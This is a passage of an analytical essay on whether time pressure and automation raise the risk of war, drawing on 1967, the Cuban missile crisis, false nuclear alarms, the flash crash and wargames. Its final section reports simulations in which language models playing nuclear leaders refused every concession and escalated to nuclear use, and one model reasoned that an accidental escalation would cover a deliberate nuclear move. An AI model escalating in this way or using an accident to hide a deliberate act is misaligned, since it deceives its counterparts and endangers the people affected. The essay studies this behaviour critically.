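In the June 1967 war the governments had more time, and one side gained far more by striking first. On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt, falsely, that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, sent away the UN peacekeepers there, and on 22 May closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said for ten years that it would treat closing the straits as an act of war.

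Egypt had time to check the Soviet report. Its chief of staff flew to Syria on 14 May and found no sign of an Israeli build-up. President Nasser continued anyway, perhaps because the move had already made him popular across the Arab world, and perhaps because he did not want to retreat. Having time to learn that an alarm was false does not always lead leaders to calm down.

Most of Israel's army consisted of reservists, and full mobilisation took about one in ten of the population away from their normal lives. Farms and factories could not run like that for months, while Egypt could leave its regular soldiers in the desert much longer. Because waiting damaged Israel's economy, a smaller fear of attack was enough to justify striking first. Israel's cabinet split evenly on 27 May over whether to attack, and the next day it decided to give American diplomacy more time. Jordan signed a defence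 pact with Egypt on 30 May, and the Israeli cabinet voted for war on 4 June.

The next morning the Israeli air force sent almost every combat aircraft it had against Egypt's airfields and kept only 12 fighters at home. It destroyed about 300 aircraft in a few hours, most of them on the ground, and the war was over in six days.

Whether Israel pre-empted an attack is still in dispute. Egypt had massed its forces, and by most accounts its commanders had prepared an air attack for late May, which Nasser called off after American and Soviet warnings. But American intelligence expected Israel to win even if the Arab states attacked first, though with heavier losses, and an Egyptian vice-president was due in Washington for talks on 7 June. In 1982 Prime Minister Menachem Begin, who had been in the 1967 cabinet, said that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack,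 and that Israel had decided to attack him.

Israel might instead have been fighting a preventive war or enforcing its stated position on the straits. These motives are hard to separate because each would have led to the same action. The case does show that a huge first-strike advantage can make a government impatient even when it has had three weeks to think.

### Three wars out of 67

Fear of an imminent attack seems rarely to start wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the American political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. Of 67 wars between states since 1816, he found three that qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the war of June 1967. He thought the attackers had other motives even in these.

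Reiter's explanation for the small number was largely political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies and its own public. With this in mind, France put off full mobilisation in 1914 until Germany had issued its ultimatums. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, rivals can also rarely be certain whether the other side's preparations are aggressive or defensive. Schelling feared that such doubt would make leaders attack, but in most crises it seems to have made them wait.

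In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) reached a much larger number, classing between 19% and 33% of 79 major wars from 1816 to 1997 as pre-emptive or preventive. His best estimate was 29%, or about 23 wars. He assumed that a state content with the status quo almost always attacks for one of these two reasons, but he could not separate them because his databases did not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. Most of the 23 wars could therefore be preventive, which would not contradict Reiter.

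A better objection to relying on Reiter's count is that a first-strike advantage can help cause a war without being its main cause. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* makes this point about bargaining. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 15. Fighting is worth 35 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them between 35 and 65.

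| Chance of winning for the side that strikes first | Value of striking first | Share that one side can get in a deal both prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 35 to 65 |
| 60% | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| 70% | 55 | No such deal |

In the middle row, peace is still possible, but the two sides have much less room for error. If they then go to war because one misjudges the other's resolve, a historian will blame the misjudgement, and the war will not appear on Reiter's list.

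The count of pre-emptive wars is also a poor measure of speed. China took weeks to enter the Korean War, and Israel waited three weeks in 1967, so two of the three wars were not fast reactions. Only the First World War began with the rapid exchange of moves that people usually have in mind, and Zagare's account explains that war almost entirely without pre-emption. Pre-emption can still be a serious danger, even if it has appeared only a few times in two centuries, because one of those cases was the First World War.

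### Thirteen days in 1962

President Kennedy had read Tuchman's book not long before he learned, on 16 October 1962, that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The National Interest's *The Great War* says her argument about timetables was mistaken but had considerable value in the missile crisis. Kennedy took from the book a fear of being carried along by events, which may have been useful.

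During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was at first inclined to order an air strike. After most of a week of secret discussion, he settled on a naval blockade. On 21 October an air force general confirmed that a strike could not be sure of destroying every missile. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that the president and his advisers would have chosen something much riskier if they'd had only 24 hours to decide.

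This is the best evidence in the three crises that time can change a decision. Between the first day and the fifth, the same leaders changed which way they leaned, although their aims and the missiles they faced had not changed. They also avoided a danger they did not know about. The Soviets had several times as many troops in Cuba as American intelligence estimated, along with nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, and an invasion after an air strike might have faced both.

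Some events moved faster than the leaders. The worst day was 27 October:

- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow.
- Another U-2 lost its way near the North Pole and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went to escort it home.
- American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

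The captain of B-59 had no contact with Moscow and, by some accounts, thought that war might have started and wanted to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, reportedly talked him out of it, though the crew's memories differ. In each of these cases, people far from their capitals had to act on local information before a leader could respond, and no machine acted on its own.

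Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a spy plane, the air force would attack the missile site responsible. When the Soviets shot down the first U-2 several days later, Kennedy told his advisers to wait. An automated response would have launched the attack as agreed, which could have made the loss of the plane much more serious.

Slow communication did clear harm during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had told Moscow what signals its ships would use to make submarines surface, but the message apparently never reached the submarines. On 24 October Kennedy's advisers thought that Soviet ships carrying missiles were about to meet the blockade, although the most important ones had turned back more than a day earlier. On 26 October Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sent a letter hinting at a deal, but it took almost 12 hours to arrive in full. By the next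 morning he had publicly made a harder demand, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and the Americans could not tell which message reflected his real position. On 28 October he accepted a settlement by radio broadcast because the normal channels were too slow. The two governments set up the Moscow–Washington hotline the following year.

Slow messages may also have helped, though the evidence for this is more speculative. The leaders could not exchange threats minute by minute, so each had hours to redraft an angry reply and to wait before reacting to a bad report. But the delay helped only because both men wanted a way out. The settlement also included a real concession, Kennedy's secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. Nobody had made Austria-Hungary or Russia a comparable offer in time in 1914.

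Three famous crises can't show how often haste leads to war, and neither could Holsti's two. Comparing a leader's decisions within each crisis is more useful. Kennedy and the Tsar changed their minds after a few more hours or days, while Nasser learned the truth and carried on. But we can learn little from even these comparisons about a decision that leaders have to make in ten minutes.

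## What false nuclear alarms show

No leader has had to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons while an enemy's missiles were in the air. The closest evidence comes from times when a warning system reported an attack that wasn't happening.

### Thirty minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, while a bomber takes hours. In the early 1960s, American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile. Later satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, gave 25 to 30 minutes. One radar system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines off the coast. These figures come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

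A government that plans to launch on warning must fire its missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. The timeline below combines these figures with the three to seven minutes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, expected a president to have. The five minutes for assessment are an assumption.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Detection: satellites pick up the missiles' heat |
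| About 15 | Detection: radars confirm the missiles |
| 15–20 | Assessment: officers judge the reports and reach the president |
| 20 to 23–27 | Consultation: the president talks to advisers and decides |
| 23–27 to 30 | Order: the command reaches the crews and their missiles leave |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

The missiles have completed half their flight before radars can confirm what the satellites detected, and every minute spent consulting leaves less time to send the order. An attack from a nearby submarine leaves no time for these steps.

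American officers assessed warnings in three levels of telephone conference, according to Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held the lowest-level conference 147 times to examine possible threats to North America, in addition to thousands of routine calls. The next level, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior officers and could set aircraft moving. The highest level would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

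By 1979 the American nuclear war plan included an option to launch missiles while under attack. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, Odom joined a call about a radar report, made with "high confidence", of a submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon. In his memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he described wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The rules required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted moment of impact passed. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

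### A simulated attack, November 1979

Five weeks later, on 9 November, the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A simulated attack had entered the live system, which automatically passed the warning to other command centres.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode in a report to Carter, filed at the White House with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly. Within a minute they saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

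Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, and the Union of Concerned Scientists say that nuclear missile and bomber crews also went on alert. Brown told Carter in a classified report that month that no nuclear forces had gone on alert. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but his report still seems better evidence than accounts written decades later.

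NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers blamed a training tape that somebody had loaded by mistake.

Carter wrote on Brown's report that this was "a serious mistake" and that he should have heard about it immediately, according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*. In a secret complaint, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, called the error "fraught with a tremendous danger".

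### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them attack messages that reported zero missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June the error lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, pieced together that night's events on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), mostly from official documents that don't always agree.

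| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2.27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2.29 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews stop the engines but stay aboard |
| 2.31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2.37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
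| 2.39 | The Pentagon calls a first-level conference |
| 2.40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2.49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2.51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.54 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack |
| 2.57 | The conference ends |
| 2.58 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had reason to disbelieve the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. NORAD's own screen showed no missiles because it received its data by another route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

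Three days later, NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault when it happened again. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The conference ended about four minutes after the first false display, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

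Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980. The hour and the missile numbers fit June better, although Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November. On both dates, officers in the command posts doubted the data within the first minute or two, so if Gates's account is accurate, the alarm reached Brzezinski before their doubts did.

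### The Soviet satellites and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even and could not be sure for 23 minutes. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile engines. There is no sign that Soviet nuclear forces moved.

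The timing made this alarm more dangerous than the American ones. Since 1981, the KGB's main objective had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 senior Soviet officials feared a Western attack, to varying degrees.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, but he did not control any missiles. His superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch, probably without radar confirmation. The evidence is also weaker than for the American alarms, because most of it comes from what Petrov and his former colleagues said years later.

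On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a research rocket rising off the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its early path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The radar crew had not received the notice of the launch that Norway had sent Russia weeks before.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which linked him to his commanders, for the first time. Some accounts also say that Russian forces received an order to raise their readiness. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It landed near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Specialists disagree about whether Yeltsin's advisers ever took the threat seriously. Relations with the United States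 were fairly good at the time, so the advisers had little reason to expect an attack.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, the system required signs such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

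Accounts differ on how much those officers could decide. Only Russian records could resolve that question or show whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. The American analyst Bruce Blair said he was uneasy that the system combined so much automation with so few people.

Supporters of a system like Perimeter argue that leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait. If Perimeter did require explosions, it was safer in one respect than launching on warning, because neither Petrov's satellites nor the Norwegian rocket could have triggered it alone. A false report of explosions during a breakdown in communications might have triggered it. It would also have calmed mainly Soviet leaders, since American leaders did not know about it and so it gave them no extra reason to hold back.

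### How close these alarms came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms did not bring the United States anywhere near nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step. GAO's auditors were more worried. They wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

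Both judgements can be right. Nobody in the declassified American documents proposed firing a missile, and the president never joined a conference. But crews started the engines of nuclear bombers. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond. That could begin a threat spiral in which each side reacts to the other's precautions. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

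The procedures did not work well. In October 1979 the duty officer avoided a larger alarm by not following them. On 3 June 1980 the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time real missiles would have landed. Hart and Goldwater say it was called to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this hard to believe, because NORAD had already judged the information false. He thinks the officers followed their checklists even though their sensor data showed no attack, and he concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little.

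Independent sensors did more to expose these errors than anyone's hesitation did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apparently drew the same lesson. In June 1980 they ordered commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless sensor data confirmed them, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. Hesitation still mattered because it gave people time to check the sensors. Petrov's case is the best evidence for the importance of individual judgement, but it is also the most weakly documented.

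It also helped that the alarms came in peacetime. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, a single alarm raised leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to 50%. On a quiet night they might start from 1 in 10,000, and the same alarm would raise their estimate to only about 1 in 1,100. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are therefore weak evidence of how the same officers would have behaved during something like the Cuban missile crisis. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if relations had been tenser or a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment.

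### Only the alarms that ended well

Every alarm on record ended without nuclear war, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose there have been 40 alarms serious enough to involve senior officers. The chance of getting through all of them without a war would be 67% if each carried a 1% risk, and 96% if each carried a 0.1% risk. Survival would be unsurprising in either case, although one risk is ten times the other.

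No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so historians also cannot compare these alarms with ones that did, to see whether cross-checks or calm officers were missing. The nearest substitute is a mistake with conventional weapons, such as the one in 2003 when an American Patriot crew, which also had the final say over firing, shot down a British Tornado jet.

NORAD also kept no record of false messages from its computers before June 1980, though its staff thought they occurred two or three times a year. Dull incidents are also easy to forget. In June 1978, for example, a computer error at one radar caused a conference that lasted seven minutes (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*). The famous cases are therefore probably more dramatic than the typical alarm, which makes the record of false alarms look worse than it should, but the record also looks better than it should because it includes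 no alarm that ended in war.

### AI in warning and command

Computers have handled parts of nuclear warning and command since the 1960s, mostly by following fixed rules. Governments have disclosed much less about their use of machine learning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, with people keeping authority over them. It is unclear from his statement which warning systems use AI, or for what.

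The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out, so the promise seems to cover warning of an attack. But it would still allow software to prepare the assessment that an officer then approves, and officers were also in the loop during the false alarms of June 1980.

The officers could at least compare a strange number with separate readings from satellites and radars. Podvig asks what would have happened if a sophisticated AI program had produced the warning on the screen. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the program had reached its assessment. Software that merged all the sensor data into one high-confidence assessment could hide the discrepancies that exposed these errors. Horowitz adds that governments trusting such software might employ fewer watch officers,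 leaving nobody to question a warning as Petrov did.

AI could also have shortened the June alarm. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor data would have found the mismatch in seconds. After the failures, NORAD added simpler checks of those messages and a screen that showed staff what they were sending.

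## What happens when automated systems face each other

When two rivals automate their responses, a mistake by one side's machine can set off the other's. Most of the evidence about what happens next comes from outside real wars. In financial markets, machines react to each other with real money at stake, and researchers have used wargames and simulated crises to study the military case.

### Twenty minutes in a futures market

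The crash of 6 May 2010 began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and shares, gave the official account in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). The following sequence comes from an edited version of that report's summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

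| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2.30 | Worry about Greek debt has pushed share prices down, and the E-Mini has less than half its early-morning level of buy orders |
| 2.32 | A mutual-fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders, who bought some of the first contracts, start selling them; the price falls about 3% |
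| 2.45.13 to 2.45.27 | The same traders pass contracts rapidly back and forth; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2.45.28 | The exchange's computers halt E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2.45.33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| 2.45 to 3.00 | Some individual shares trade for a penny, others for as much as $100,000 |
| 2.51 | The selling program stops |

The company's program aimed only to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, handled partly by hand and with regard to price and time, had taken more than five hours.

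High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell quickly and avoid holding much for long. When they had bought as many contracts as they wanted, they sold, largely to each other. In about 15 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program was set to sell 9% of trading volume, so those trades alone called for about 2,400 more sales, although the traders had taken almost nothing off the market.

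None of these machines had to malfunction for the crash to happen. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation based on detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the three days before. The regulators put more weight on how the selling program interacted with the traders' strategies. Both accounts can be right, because a trading rule that was harmless on earlier days can do damage when another machine starts following a new rule.

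### Why five seconds helped

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says that traders used the pause to enter, change or cancel orders, which led to the recovery. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also credited the pause with giving traders time to reassess and programs time to reset.

The selling program did not change its behaviour. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45 and sold the rest over the next few minutes as the price rose. The market had lacked buyers, and the regulators thought prices had moved too fast for buyers to keep up. This resembles the case in the lagged arms-race equations where reaction is instant and restraint is late. The pause delayed the reaction until restraint could catch up.

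Other pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop if prices moved too far. When the systems stopped, staff had to work out whether the data were wrong and how much the firm could lose, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could handle only some of the stocks they usually traded. With so few buyers left, orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids of a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades.

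A halt that stopped everyone at once helped end the first crisis, but separate halts helped cause the second. The SEC and the exchanges soon began testing a rule that would stop trading in a share for five minutes on every American market if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Where the comparison with war fails

The crash supports the idea of a "flash war" in some respects. Each firm had a sensible rule but could not see the others' rules. The selling program responded to activity as if it were demand, much as a warning system might respond to a rival's precautions as if they were an attack. Returning control to people during the crisis also worked poorly, because they could not handle the volume.

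But a falling price attracts bargain hunters. Investors who wanted to hold E-Minis bought about ten times as many, net, as they had in the same 13 minutes of the previous three days. Their buying worked against the fall but wasn't enough to stop it. Damage to an army attracts no such help, and may encourage the enemy to strike again.

Also, unlike the many traders who left the market that afternoon, a state under attack can't leave, and if it pauses alone it may lose forces it could have used. But ships and aircraft take far longer to move than an electronic order, so an exchange of fire between them would usually leave more time to respond than the E-Mini did. The comparison fits cyberattacks and air defences better than a whole war.

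### RAND's wargame

RAND looked at the military case in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. They used a wargame to explore whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to equally rapid escalation. In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems.

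RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems in the game led to escalation that nobody intended. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to show resolve. A government that switches its forces to a more autonomous mode tells its rival that it has given up some of its chances to back down. That message is intended for people, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

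Automation creates a problem that doesn't arise when people control both sides. Suppose one government sets its ships to return fire automatically as a warning, then keeps them out of the disputed area to show that it wants to talk. A human rival may notice both gestures. An automated system that tracks only weapons and positions might classify the new setting as a threat without accounting for the reason for the withdrawal. RAND suggests that the mix of people and machines could affect how a crisis escalates.

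A single exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. The game was also set in the future, so its systems behaved as people imagined they would. Real systems could be more cautious, or could fail in ways that nobody involved thought of.

Other research gives some support to the players' use of autonomy as a signal. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested how people respond to nuclear threats that rely on automated systems. According to Payne's description of their experiments in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), such threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. This gives governments a reason to automate even when they don't need the speed. But a survey of how believable a threat seems doesn't measure the danger, which lies in what happens after a false alarm or after the rival has already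 given way. An automated threat also deters only if the rival knows about it, and American leaders did not know about Perimeter.

### When nobody is on board

Removing people from a weapon can also make a crisis calmer. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

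Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this contrast in an experiment. He gave 28 people with military experience, in seven teams, the same fictional crisis, in which Katunia, a hostile state, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

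| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, chance would produce this split between the three teams that wanted strikes and the other four only once in 35 tries. Lin-Greenberg also reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result. The drone teams chose protests, changed flight routes or made a show of force, though most of them worried about looking weak. One of them threatened to use force if the incident happened again.

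These experiments show what people do after losing a machine. The teams had half an hour and no opponent responding to them, so the results are weak evidence about machines that choose their own responses in seconds. They don't contradict RAND's game, in which the speed of autonomous systems caused the trouble. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits well with Lin-Greenberg's findings, and would make sense if a government that can easily accept the loss of a drone has also risked less by sending it.

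The calming effect may be offset if governments use drones more often. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make governments readier to use force because it seems less risky. If losing a drone is an eighth as likely to bring a retaliatory strike as losing a crewed aircraft, but governments lose eight times as many drones, the number of retaliatory strikes stays the same. In a later book, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Seed Daily. States then have more hostile acts short of war to choose from. Whether this makes war less likely depends on whether they escalate beyond those acts, and Lin-Greenberg expects states to lose patience after repeated losses.

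### Twenty-one nuclear crises between language models

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran games in which language models made all the decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself.

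Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. The choice came from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each option a number so that he could measure escalation. These are some of them:

| Value | Option |
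|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | A limited nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten the rival's major cities and demand surrender |
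| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike as a last warning |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

Nine of the games were open-ended, although the models were told that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline at turn 12, 15 or 20, when the side with more territory would win. A large enough lead ended either kind of game early.

| | Open-ended games | Games with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's median peak | 175 | 900 |
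| Claude's median peak | About 850 | About 850 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when given a deadline. Without a deadline, it usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, its typical peak lay between threatening the rival's cities and preparing a last warning. The numbers are only labels, so the rise in its typical peak from 175 to 900 doesn't mean it escalated five times as much.

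No model chose any of the eight concessions in the tournament. The mildest option the models chose was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their decisions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Payne also reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games. That figure appears to count every choice valued at 450 or more, and two of those options, at 850 and 950, are threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents.

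Under the accident rule, a nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps without the player's consent. GPT-5.2 had chosen level 950 in one game and 725 in the other. A three-step accident from 175 leads to a limited nuclear strike, but from 725 it leads to all-out war. The rival saw the move but never learned that it was an accident. Models sometimes exploited such misunderstandings instead of trying to clear them up. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident would cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

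### What the deadlines do and don't show

Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, so time pressure may not explain why GPT-5.2 went from restrained to aggressive. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while the games with deadlines were about scarce minerals, a military standoff, the survival of a regime and fear of a first strike. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Those instructions could lead a model to escalate to nuclear war even without a deadline.

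Payne acknowledges that he can't fully isolate the effect of time, but argues that GPT-5.2's behavior changed too consistently across scenarios for the details of each scenario to explain the change. The minerals scenario gives his argument some support, because it had no threat of annihilation, yet GPT-5.2 peaked between 450 and 725 in the two games it played there, compared with 125 to 450 in all its open-ended games. But the winner in that scenario took everything, which may also explain the higher peaks, and two games are a very small sample.

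A deadline in turns also doesn't reduce the time a model has to think on each turn. GPT-5.2 went through the same three stages on the last turn as on the first. It was less like a president with ten minutes to decide than like the German leaders before 1914 who thought they had a few years left to fight Russia. Psychologists have found that people judge worse when hurried, but these games can't show whether machines do too. To test that, researchers would have to limit how much a model could reason before it chose.

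A fixed final turn also changes the incentives. In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for most of the crisis. On turn 19, Gemini expected a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes. A player about to lose everything when the game ends has little reason to fear later retaliation, which governments in a real crisis would have to face.

The scoring rewarded escalation too. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon at a lower level. Several scenarios also stated that backing down would bring defections or further challenges. Payne suggests that training might make models unable to capitulate, or that models might treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation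 is that, under the rules, a player that conceded would usually have lost territory at once.

The comparison between opponents is cleaner because these games all used the alliance scenario. A game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended after 16 turns, while one between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going above 125, the first step of nuclear signalling. These are single games, but they suggest that escalation depends on which systems meet, as it depends on both sides' reaction coefficients in Richardson's equations. A government that tested its system only against copies of that system could be badly misled.

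### Older models and human players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known earlier experiment, which raised similar concerns. It simulated eight invented countries over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each run, one language model played all eight countries. The experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

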